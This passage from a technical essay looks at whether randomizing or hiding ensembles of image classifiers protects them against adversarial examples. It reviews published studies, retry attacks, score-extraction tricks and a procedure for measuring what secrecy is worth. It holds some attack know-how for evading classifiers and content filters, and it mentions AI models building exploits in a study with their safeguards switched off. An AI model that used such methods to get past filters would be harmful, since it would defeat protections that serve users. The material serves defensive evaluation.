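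The same thing happens with a larger secret. Suppose the content filter chooses five of 50 public models and takes a majority vote, and a wording fools ten of the 50. That wording would fool a majority in 102,252 of the 2,118,760 possible sets, or 4.8%.

| The attacker's input | Fixed choice, any number of tries | Fresh choice, 1 try | Fresh choice, 10 tries | Fresh choice, 100 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
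| Fools one of four members; the system draws one | 25% | 25% | 94% | more than 99.99% |
| Fools ten of 50 models; the system draws five, which vote | 4.8% | 4.8% | 39% | 99.3% |

When an attacker can keep trying, security depends on how small the chance of success is on each try. An attacker can also keep trying random keys against a cipher, but each try is practically certain to fail. To limit an attacker with 5,000 tries to less than a 1% chance of success, a randomized classifier would have to keep the chance per try below about one in 500,000.

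Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, named this weakness the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking their parents for things. If a randomized classifier gets an input right with probability p, the chance that it is right N times in a row is pᴺ, which shrinks with every try unless p is 1. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so repeating an input doesn't help the attacker.

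They demonstrated it on randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. They compared it with a version that uses the same noise for every query. As the number of tries grew, the randomized version's accuracy fell below the fixed version's, even with 100 noisy copies per vote, as in the original defence.

Lucas and colleagues then tested whether the randomness had helped. They removed it from three published defences and attacked each one with full knowledge of how it worked. Two were about as robust as before. The third cleans up images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and its robust accuracy fell from 88% to 67%. Alternating between two fixed noise patterns brought it back to 83%, and three patterns matched the original. Most of the protection seems to come from combining several noisy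 views or from cleaning the image, and a system can do both without making new random choices each time.

Whether retries help depends on what the attacker wants. Someone uploading a banned file needs only one success, but someone who wants a camera to misread a road sign in every frame gains little from a 25% chance per frame, since four wrong answers in a row would happen only 0.4% of the time. Account bans limit retries but give little protection at these odds. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, an attacker with a 25% chance per try gets through within seven tries 87% of the time.

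A system could also derive its draw from the input and a secret key, so the same file always gets the same member. The attacker would then change one pixel to get a new draw, and the altered image would probably still fool the same member as before.

Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, added random choices both when training a random forest and when using it, and reported better robustness in spam and intrusion detection. But in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), a simulated attacker submitted every probe several times and discarded those that got inconsistent answers, which raised the attack's success rate by 16.7%.

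### Why the first tests were too optimistic

A randomized ensemble might still do better than a single model on an attacker's first try, and early results suggested a large gain. These ensembles ran one member per query, so answering a query took no more computation than with a single model. Pinot and colleagues built the best-known version in 2020. They trained one model on adversarial examples in the usual way, trained a second on the adversarial examples that fooled the first, and picked one of the two at random for each query. Robust accuracy seemed to rise by about 15 percentage points.

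Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this gain came from a flaw in the test. The attacker in the test knew both members and the odds of each, and followed the gradient of their average loss, which can fail to fool either member even when each could be fooled separately. Suppose the two members are equally likely to be chosen and an attacker may move an input a total distance of 1. Moving it 0.9 north fools the first member, and moving it 0.9 east fools the second. The average direction is north-east, which takes the input only 0.71 north and 0.71 east and fools neither. Going straight north would have fooled the first member and so worked half the time.

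Their own attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time. For each member, it finds the nearest point where that member would give a different answer, adjusts the change to the image to reach it, and keeps the adjustment only if the ensemble's average accuracy doesn't go up. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for models trained with adversarial examples.

| Model and data | Single model | Random pair, old test | Random pair, ARC |
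| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 51.88 | 63.86 | 48.65 |
| ResNet-20, SVHN (house numbers) | 53.55 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

The random pair did worse than the single model in every case. The system picked the first member about 90% of the time, so if the attacker always fooled the second member and fooled the first as often as before, robust accuracy would be 0.9 × 45.66 = 41.1%, which is close to the result in the first row. Running the old attack longer or from more starting points wouldn't have exposed the problem. When Dbouk and Shanbhag restarted it from ten random points, the pair looked slightly more robust, at 62.95%.

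### When a random draw helps

A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when drawing between members does help. Let η₁ and η₂ be the error rates of two members under attack. Let p be the share of inputs for which the attacker can fool either member but has no single change that fools both. Drawing at random beats the better member only if

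p > |η₁ − η₂|,

and in that case the best choice is a fair coin, with an error rate of

½(η₁ + η₂ − p).

If both members have an error rate of 50% under attack and p is 20%, the random pair gets 40% wrong. If the second member has no robustness of its own, its error rate is 100%, and the random pair beats the first member alone only if p exceeds 50%. The 2020 design could not work because p can't be larger than the first member's error rate, η₁, which is 50% here.

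They also proved that if the members of a larger ensemble have error rates η₁, η₂ and so on, in increasing order, no random draw among them can have an error rate below the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3 and so on. Four members with an error rate of 50% each could reach 12.5% at best, and only if no change ever fooled two of them. Real members are much too similar to meet that condition.

Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to train better ensembles, adding members one at a time so that each was robust on its own and failed on different changes from the others. They tested the ensembles with ARC. On CIFAR-10, a single ResNet-18 reached 48.7% robust accuracy. Four members with one drawn at random per query reached 52.13%, and an ensemble that averaged four members on every query reached 52.15%. The random ensemble needed 1.1 billion arithmetic operations per image, and the averaged one needed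 4.4 billion. Under the earlier cost model, the operator would get the robustness of a four-member ensemble for $200 a day instead of $800, but would still have to store four models.

Choosing a member at random for each query loses this advantage if the attacker can retry. The error rates in the theory are averages over the random draw, so an input that fools one of four members counts as a quarter of an error. An attacker who can keep trying needs to fool only one member. The error rate then rises to the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool at least one member, which can't be lower than the weakest member's error rate. In the example with two members at 50%, retries erase the ten points gained from the coin. In the CIFAR-10 result, the first member is the same single ResNet-18, so the random ensemble's accuracy under attack would fall to 48.7% or below, while the averaged ensemble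 would keep its 52.15%.

Drawing one member per query therefore gradually turns into the weakest voting rule in the content filter table, the rule that blocks a post only if all five members vote to block it. Honest users don't get that rule's low false alarm rate, because they submit a post once and face one member's 10% error rate instead of the majority vote's 0.86%.

### Random transformations of the input

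Other defences keep one model and randomly transform its input, for example by rotating the image, blurring it or adding noise. The best-known, *BaRT* (2019), applied a long random sequence of such changes, and its paper claimed 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier work. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) points out that such a model is in effect an ensemble with a vast number of members, which share their parameters and differ only in how they transform the image. An attacker can build an adversarial image using some transformations, and it may also work against the ones the system draws.

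Sitawarin and colleagues built the strongest defence they could, choosing from 33 transformations and tuning the settings automatically, and then attacked it with full knowledge of its design. The usual attack computes the loss for each of several random draws and averages the gradients. Their attack averaged the model's raw scores before computing the loss, gave more weight to the parts of the gradient that carry over best between models, and combined the directions of many earlier steps. All three changes reduce the noise that the random draws add to the attacker's gradient estimates. The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet.

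| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.12 | 89.04 |
| AutoAttack with averaging | 61.13 | 85.46 |
| Usual averaging attack | 33.83 | 70.79 |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 29.91 | 6.34 |

On Imagenette, robust accuracy fell from about 71% to 6%. A model trained on adversarial examples, without random transformations, reached 37%. On CIFAR-10, the transformations gave some protection, but less than adversarial training, which reached 45% to 47%.

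The AutoAttack row matters for the random ensemble of Iijima and colleagues because the ensemble's 76.50% came from Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack. Sitawarin and colleagues explain that AutoAttack is poorly suited to randomized models because, to save time, each of its attacks usually stops at the first wrong answer. A deterministic model will repeat that answer, but a randomized model may have given it by chance and get the same image right on the next draw. A good attack on a randomized model would continue until the image fooled most draws. AutoAttack's special mode for randomized models did even worse on Imagenette, leaving accuracy at 88.62%, and it omits Square Attack.

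### Was the 76.50% result a fair test?

The published descriptions of tests on the random ensemble don't mention trying a finished adversarial example more than once or averaging over repeated queries. Such averaging could cancel the noise that hinders Square Attack.

Recent work suggests that averaging helps attackers a lot. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested several randomized defences of a CIFAR-10 classifier against a Square Attack that repeats each query up to ten times and averages the answers. With 1,000 steps, or at most 10,000 queries per image, the attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one existing defence and 70% of the time against two others. It succeeded less often against the paper's own defence, which multiplies all the scores by a random number. But that defence shouldn't hinder an attacker who uses only the label, because multiplying every score by the same positive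 number doesn't change which label scores highest.

Researchers now usually run more than one check on a randomized defence. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which proposes such a defence, warns that tests can easily overstate their robustness. It reports results for gradient attacks of increasing length, AutoAttack's mode for randomized models with averaging, transfer attacks and Square Attack. Its CIFAR-10 model classified 86.81% of images correctly without an attack and 81.81% under Square Attack. Sitawarin and colleagues' results are a reason to be careful with the AutoAttack check.

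For Iijima and colleagues' system there is an even more direct method than averaging, if it returns its full scores. The four-member version averages either three members or all four, which gives only five possible combinations. Submitting one image repeatedly therefore produces only five different sets of scores, and the attacker would see all five after about 11 to 17 queries on average, depending on how the system makes the draw. The set that equals the average of the other four comes from the full ensemble. Call the four members' scores for "cat" f₁ to f₄ and their sum F. The combination that leaves out member 1 returns

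T₁ = (F − f₁) / 3,

and so f₁ = F − 3T₁. The attacker gets F by multiplying the full average by four, and can then work out what each member said about the image. A fixed ensemble that always averages the same members never reveals this. The random draw was supposed to hide information, and in this design it gives some away.

The attacker can then run Square Attack on the full average, which no longer contains any noise. This is the same as attacking the fixed four-member ensemble, whose accuracy Square Attack cut to 1.54%. The full average is also the average of the groups of three, so an image that fools it also fools at least one of those groups and would get through after a few retries. If the original attack took 5,000 queries per image, this version would take roughly 55,000 to 85,000. A service that limits queries might well stop it, but 76.50% still greatly overstates the protection.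 Rounding the scores or returning only a label would make the calculation harder, as would a larger pool, though five members still allow only 16 combinations of three or more.

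## When does hiding a fixed ensemble help, and how can the benefit be measured?

Hiding a fixed ensemble does little against an attacker who can send it thousands of queries, but it is more likely to help when the attacker gets only a few. An airport gate that compares faces with passport photos might call a guard after one failed match, and someone attacking a company with malware may get a single try before the security team looks into the alarm. Such an attacker has to prepare the input on other models and hope that it also fools the ensemble. Hiding the ensemble then helps to the extent that it leaves the attacker with worse models to practise on.

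### Public models and no queries

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed *PubDef* to defend against an attacker who can download every public model for the task but can't train one, doesn't know the target's parameters or training data, and can't send enough queries to run a search. They think these assumptions fit login checks and malware detection, where a failed attack gives the attacker away at once, as well as services with other defences against query attacks.

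PubDef is a single model trained on adversarial examples made in advance against a few public models, four for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. The researchers tested it against 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 attack methods, and reported accuracy under the most damaging combination. They also ran Square Attack. The table compares PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with that of an ordinary model and the best published adversarially trained model of the same design.

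| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | PubDef |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.3 | 85.3 | 96.1 |
| Worst of 264 transfer attacks | 0.0 | 68.8 | 88.6 |
| Square Attack, 100 queries | 36.6 | 77.9 | 55.2 |
| Square Attack, 1,000 queries | 0.2 | 67.3 | 8.8 |

Against transfer attacks, PubDef was almost 20 percentage points more accurate than adversarial training, and it lost almost no accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, its accuracy under transfer attack was 63.0%, compared with 36.2% for adversarial training. But a white-box attack with enough steps cut PubDef's accuracy to 0%, so its protection depends entirely on the attacker not having the parameters.

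The advantage disappears quickly when attackers can query the model. After 100 queries per image, PubDef's accuracy was already 23 points below that of adversarial training, and after 1,000 it was not much better than having no defence. Adding random noise brought its accuracy after 1,000 queries back up to 79.8% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by seven points, and attackers can sometimes average such noise away. The test with 100 queries may also overstate PubDef's robustness, because Square Attack starts from scratch. Cai and colleagues' attack, which starts from public models and uses queries only to adjust their weights, needed two or three queries per image against ordinary classifiers.

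Sitawarin and colleagues also tested two defences, DVERGE and TRS, that train the members of an ensemble to fail on different inputs. With adversarial training added, these ensembles kept 59.6% and 66.7% accuracy against the same transfer attacks on CIFAR-10. Both did worse than the single adversarially trained model, and much worse than PubDef. Hiding parameters can therefore help a lot against an attacker who can't query the model, but a single model also has parameters to hide.

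### Choosing better surrogates

The more an attacker knows about the target, the more closely they can match it. In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, identifying the target's model family improved transfer attacks by only about four percentage points. A model's training method seems to matter more. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted public models into four groups: ordinary models, two kinds of adversarially trained models, and models trained to handle common image corruptions such as blur. Leaving one group out of PubDef's training lowered its accuracy against transfer attacks by up to 31.7 points.

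In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum studied the broadest version of this distinction, whether a model has any defence at all. They ran nine transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 181 models. Earlier researchers had built 89 of these to resist adversarial examples, and the other 92 had no defence. Eighteen models served as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks reduced the targets' accuracy by, averaged over the nine attacks.

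| Target | Undefended surrogates | Defended surrogates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 4.0 |

In all four cases, attacks did more damage when the surrogate and target were either both defended or both undefended. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, defended surrogates did about three times as much damage as undefended ones. The defended surrogates didn't need to be highly robust, since a surrogate's robustness had little bearing on how well its adversarial examples transferred.

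The penalty for guessing wrong also depends on the attack. LGV, one of the nine, trains the surrogate further before using it, which Fenaux and colleagues suspect weakens the surrogate's defences. Even with defended surrogates, LGV lowered the accuracy of undefended CIFAR-10 models by 46 to 90 points, depending on the surrogate. An attacker using LGV therefore has much less need to know whether the target has a defence.

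### What is the secret worth to a careful attacker?

The gaps in the table overstate the value of secrecy because they compare an attacker who guesses right with one who guesses wrong. An attacker can also reason about what a sensible defender would do. Fenaux and colleagues modelled this with two games. In the first, a Stackelberg game, the attacker sees the defender's choice before picking surrogates. In the second, a Nash game, both choose at once without knowing the other's choice. The difference between the attacker's results in the two games measures the value of secrecy.

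VNI-FGSM, one of the strongest of the nine attacks, illustrates this on ImageNet. The numbers are the target's error rates in per cent.

| | Target undefended | Target defended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended surrogates | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogates | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the choice is public, the defender does best to run a defended model. The attacker then uses defended surrogates, and the error rate is 36.41%. If the choice is secret, the defender can do slightly better by bluffing, which means running an undefended model 21.53% of the time. An attacker with defended surrogates then gets

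0.2153 × 34.84 + 0.7847 × 36.41 = 36.07,

and one with undefended surrogates gets the same. Secrecy has lowered the error rate by 0.34 points.

On CIFAR-10, secrecy doesn't help against this attack. Attacks built on defended surrogates produce an error rate of 29.82% against undefended models and 29.47% against defended ones, so they work well in either case, and the defender gains nothing by hiding whether its model is defended.

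Fenaux and colleagues found that knowing the defender's choice helped five of nine attacks on CIFAR-10, by an average of 0.46 points, and six of nine on ImageNet, by an average of 0.33 points. These averages exclude the attacks that did not benefit; over all nine, the gains were about 0.25 and 0.22 points. When the attacker could also choose among the attacks, this knowledge added 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10. An attacker who assumes that the target has a defence loses very little by not knowing the defender's choice.

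The game also leaves out some of the risk of bluffing. In the version where the attacker picks the attack, the defender on ImageNet should run an undefended model 11.73% of the time. That model classifies ordinary images slightly more accurately, but it would have almost no protection if its parameters leaked.

### How far this carries over to ensembles

Fenaux and colleagues hid whether a model had a defence, not which models were in an ensemble. The direction of their result should carry over to ensembles, because an attacker who knows the members can use exact copies or similar models as surrogates. The size of the effect may not carry over. A model either has a defence or doesn't, and one of these is the obvious choice. But an operator may have thousands of equally good ensembles to choose from, so an attacker can't work out which one the operator picked by asking what a sensible operator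 would do.

Hiding a fixed ensemble helps less when one input can beat most of the ensembles the operator might have chosen. Suppose an operator chooses between two equally good ensembles by tossing a coin and never reveals the result. An input prepared for the right ensemble works 60% of the time, and one prepared for the wrong ensemble works 30% of the time. An attacker who knows the result succeeds 60% of the time and one who doesn't succeeds 45% of the time, so secrecy lowers the attacker's success rate by 15 percentage points. But if the attacker can prepare an input that works 55% of the time against either ensemble, secrecy lowers it by only 5 points.

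Carlini and colleagues advise anyone testing a defence to build transfer attacks against several models at once, because the resulting examples transfer better. This doesn't always help: against PubDef, examples made on four public models at once left accuracy at 91.7%, while the best attack from a single public model lowered it to 88.6%.

### What hiding a design costs the defender

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, draw lessons for AI developers from decades of debate about secrecy in computer security. They agree that hiding a design can slow attackers, who first have to work out what they are facing. But they object to relying on secrecy, which they call risky at best and a source of false security at worst.

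Anonymised data provides an example of this overconfidence. Some organisations thought anonymisation made it acceptable to publish sensitive records. Outsiders then identified people in data that AOL and Netflix had released, and researchers gradually found that no anonymisation technique worked perfectly. Organisations now seem more careful about what they publish, because other people could examine the data and the methods and expose these problems.

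The other drawback of hiding a design is that outsiders cannot examine it. Hall and colleagues credit much of the progress in computer security to the number of people who look for flaws, through published attacks, public contests to choose standards, and rewards for reporting bugs. In ensemble defences, for example, Dbouk and Shanbhag needed a public design to show that a 15-point gain from random ensembles came from an error in the test.

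Even published defences are hard to check. Carlini and colleagues mention a team that re-examined defences from a 2018 conference and took five times as long to rebuild them as to attack them. Carlini and colleagues also estimate that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one re-evaluates earlier proposals. If the design is secret, hardly anyone outside the company can do this work, although attackers still have a reason to try.

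Hall and colleagues don't ask developers to publish everything, and they point to two ways AI differs from ordinary software. A model's parameters can reveal private training data, and publishing the measure a system optimises makes it easier to game. They say the second problem has no good parallel in computer security, so defenders of secret AI designs have a better argument than designers of secret ciphers had.

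An ensemble's operator can therefore keep much of the benefit of secrecy and lose only part of the scrutiny. The operator could publish the training method, the voting rule and the test results, let outside testers examine the complete system under a confidentiality agreement, and keep only the trained members secret.

### Ensembles that ship with a product

An ensemble's members stay private only while they run on the operator's own servers. If a malware detector runs on customers' computers, every customer has a copy, including those who write malware. Malware writers can then test files against it offline, with no query limit and without leaving a trace, even before they know what is inside. Sitawarin and colleagues say that PubDef suits only models whose parameters the operator can keep secret, since attackers can reverse-engineer a model that users have on their own devices. They cite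 a 2016 study that reverse-engineered Google's filter for phishing pages.

Software makers used to get some protection because few people could read compiled code, the form in which programs ship. AI has made reading it much easier. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn security updates into attacks on computers that had not yet installed them. For 21 flaws in the core of Windows, the models received the compiled files from before and after the fix, a reconstruction of the code, an automatic comparison of the two versions and Microsoft's public notice, but no source code.

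Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, triggered 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in usage fees. It also built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a cost of $15,700. The researchers switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models for these tests.

None of these flaws involved a hidden classifier, and comparing old and new code narrowed the model's search. Working out how a shipped product combines its members' votes could be easier or harder than that. Still, an operator who relies on compiled code to hide a voting rule should expect it to delay an attacker by hours or days rather than months.

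The same study suggests that rotating members on customers' devices is hard. According to Xiao and colleagues, Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11. An operator who shipped new members this way would give attackers the new ensemble before many customers were running it. An operator with its own servers can switch members for everyone at once.

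### A procedure for measuring the benefit

The worth of a secret is the difference between how well the system does when attackers don't have it and how well it does when they do. With Q queries allowed per input, that is

worth(Q) = robust accuracy with the secret hidden − robust accuracy under full disclosure.

For PubDef on CIFAR-10, hiding the parameters adds 88.6 points when the attacker makes no queries, 55.2 with 100 queries and 8.8 with 1,000. An ensemble has several secrets, so a tester needs to hide them one at a time to measure the benefit of each.

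1. **Full disclosure.** The attacker has the members, the weights and the aggregation rule. Following the gradient of the members' average score is not enough, as the early tests of random ensembles showed. Against a majority vote of five equally weighted members, the tester can attack each of the ten possible groups of three and count a success if any of these attacks works.
2. **Weights hidden.** The attacker has the members and the rule but not the weights. The tester draws several sets of weights, and the attacker has to find inputs that work without seeing them, for instance by fooling every member.
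3. **Members hidden too.** The attacker knows the training method and data, trains a similar ensemble and attacks that. Carlini and colleagues recommend making the surrogate as similar to the target as possible.
4. **Public models only.** The attacker doesn't know the training method and uses whatever anyone can download, as in the tests of PubDef. The tester should try many combinations of surrogate and attack and report the worst result.
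5. **Queries.** The tester repeats the tests with hidden secrets, now letting the attacker also send queries, at budgets from ten to at least 100,000 per input. One set of runs should return scores and another only labels. The search should start from the best input that the attacker could prepare offline.

In all these tests, the attacker should know that the target is an ensemble, because Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing a defence against attackers who are unaware of it.

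The tester should also count results image by image. Suppose a gradient attack succeeds on images 1 to 50 out of 100, and a query attack succeeds on images 31 to 80. Each attack leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on 80 images and leaves only 20%. An attacker with full disclosure can also use queries and surrogates, so an image should count as safe under full disclosure only if all of these attacks fail on it. With this rule, the measured benefit of secrecy can't be negative.

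Weak attacks can bias the measured benefit of secrecy in either direction. If the full-disclosure attack is too weak, the system looks stronger after a leak than it is, so secrecy seems to help less than it does. If the attack on the hidden system is too weak, secrecy seems to help more than it does. Gradient attacks alone would have put the benefit of hiding Iijima and colleagues' four keys at about 98 points. But Square Attack beat their fixed ensemble without the keys, so hiding them added a point or two at most against an attacker with enough queries.

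Carlini and colleagues suggest several checks that would expose a weak test. Doubling the number of attack steps should not raise the success rate, and allowing larger changes to the images should raise it until it reaches 100%. There should be very few images on which a query attack succeeds and a full-disclosure attack fails. If there are many, the full-disclosure attack needs more work before anyone calculates the difference between its result and another attack's.

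### Reading the results

The following table shows what the procedure might produce for a five-member ensemble. The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles the published results.

| What the attacker has | Queries per input | Robust accuracy | Worth of the secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | Any | 20% | n/a |
| Members and voting rule, but not the weights | 0 | 22% | 2 points |
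| Public models only | 0 | 60% | 40 points |
| Training method, but not the members | 0 | 45% | 25 points |
| Training method, but not the members | 100 | 32% | 12 points |
| Training method, but not the members | 5,000 | 21% | 1 point |

The operator of this ensemble would gain almost nothing by hiding the weights and a good deal by hiding the members, as long as attackers could send only a few queries. When nobody can send queries, 25 points is a better estimate of what concealment adds than the 40 points against an attacker who has only public models. The other 15 points depend on nobody learning the training method, which is part of the design and which the operator can't change quickly if an employee takes it to a competitor.

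The query budget has to cover everything that one attacker can send. With a limit of 100 queries per account per day, an attacker can send 5,000 queries in one day from 50 accounts, or in 50 days from one account.

Small gaps need large tests. If robust accuracy is near 50%, and the tester measures two accuracies on separate sets of n inputs, the margin of error for the gap between them is about

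1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / n),

or 4.4 points for 1,000 inputs and 1.4 points for 10,000. Using the same inputs in both tests usually narrows the margin. A two-point gain from hiding the weights could easily be noise in a test of 1,000 images, and so could gains as small as the ones in the game on ImageNet.

Hiding an ensemble costs little, but running the extra members costs money, so the tester should also run the same procedure on a single private model. If that model kept 30% accuracy against an attacker who knew the training method and had 100 queries, the extra members would add two percentage points for $800 a day under the earlier cost model. They may add much more in other cases, as in Zimmer and Karame's transfer tests with members trained on separate data.

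Finally, the tester should simulate leaks. In one test, the tester gives the attacker one member, then two, and so on, and records accuracy each time, as Iijima and colleagues did with their keys. In another, the tester gives the attacker the complete old ensemble, replaces the members, and measures how well attacks built on the old ensemble work against the new one. If they work nearly as well as before, replacing the members deprives the attacker of exact copies but does little to stop the attacks.

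### Conditions that favour concealment

Returning only labels slows an attack, but the labels can still reveal a lot about a single model. Oh and colleagues designed images whose predicted labels showed how a digit classifier was built. For instance, a classifier would output "1" if it had a certain type of layer and "0" if it didn't. One such image identified that layer 94.8% of the time from the label alone. The same method was right only 46.5% of the time about whether a classifier was an ensemble, slightly worse than a coin toss.

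The amount of computation rotation requires depends heavily on how the operator trains the members. Sitawarin and colleagues measure training computation in epochs, where one epoch is a full pass through the data with adversarial training. A PubDef model takes the equivalent of 26 epochs, compared with 50 for an adversarially trained model. Sixteen of the 26 go into making the adversarial examples, which the operator can reuse, so each further model takes only ten. Five members would take 66 epochs instead of 250, and replacing all five would take another 50. Models that share training examples may also share weaknesses, which is a reason to run the rotation test before relying on replacements trained this way.

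An ensemble's ability to resist attacks after a leak matters most when the operator can't replace its members quickly. An attacker with full knowledge of PubDef can reduce its accuracy to zero. An adversarially trained ensemble keeps part of its protection after a leak, but it is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. The table shows when each condition favours hiding an ensemble.

| Condition | Concealment is worth having if | Concealment adds little if | How to check |
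| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few queries allowed | An attacker gets a handful of tries across all accounts, and failed tries have consequences | An attacker can send hundreds of queries per input, or run a copy offline | Measure robust accuracy at several query budgets |
| Labels only | The system returns a decision and nothing else | The system returns detailed scores, which can reveal weights and public members | Compare query attacks with and without scores |
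| Private members | The operator trained the members and runs them on its own servers | Anyone can download the members, or they ship with a product | Attack with an ensemble trained by the same method |
| Cheap rotation | The operator can replace members faster than attackers can recover them, and old attacks stop working | Replacement takes weeks, or attacks on the old members still work on the new ones | Give the attacker the old ensemble and test against the new one |
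| Tolerable strength after a leak | Robust accuracy under full disclosure is good enough until the operator can replace the members | Robust accuracy under full disclosure is close to zero | Reveal the members one at a time, then everything |
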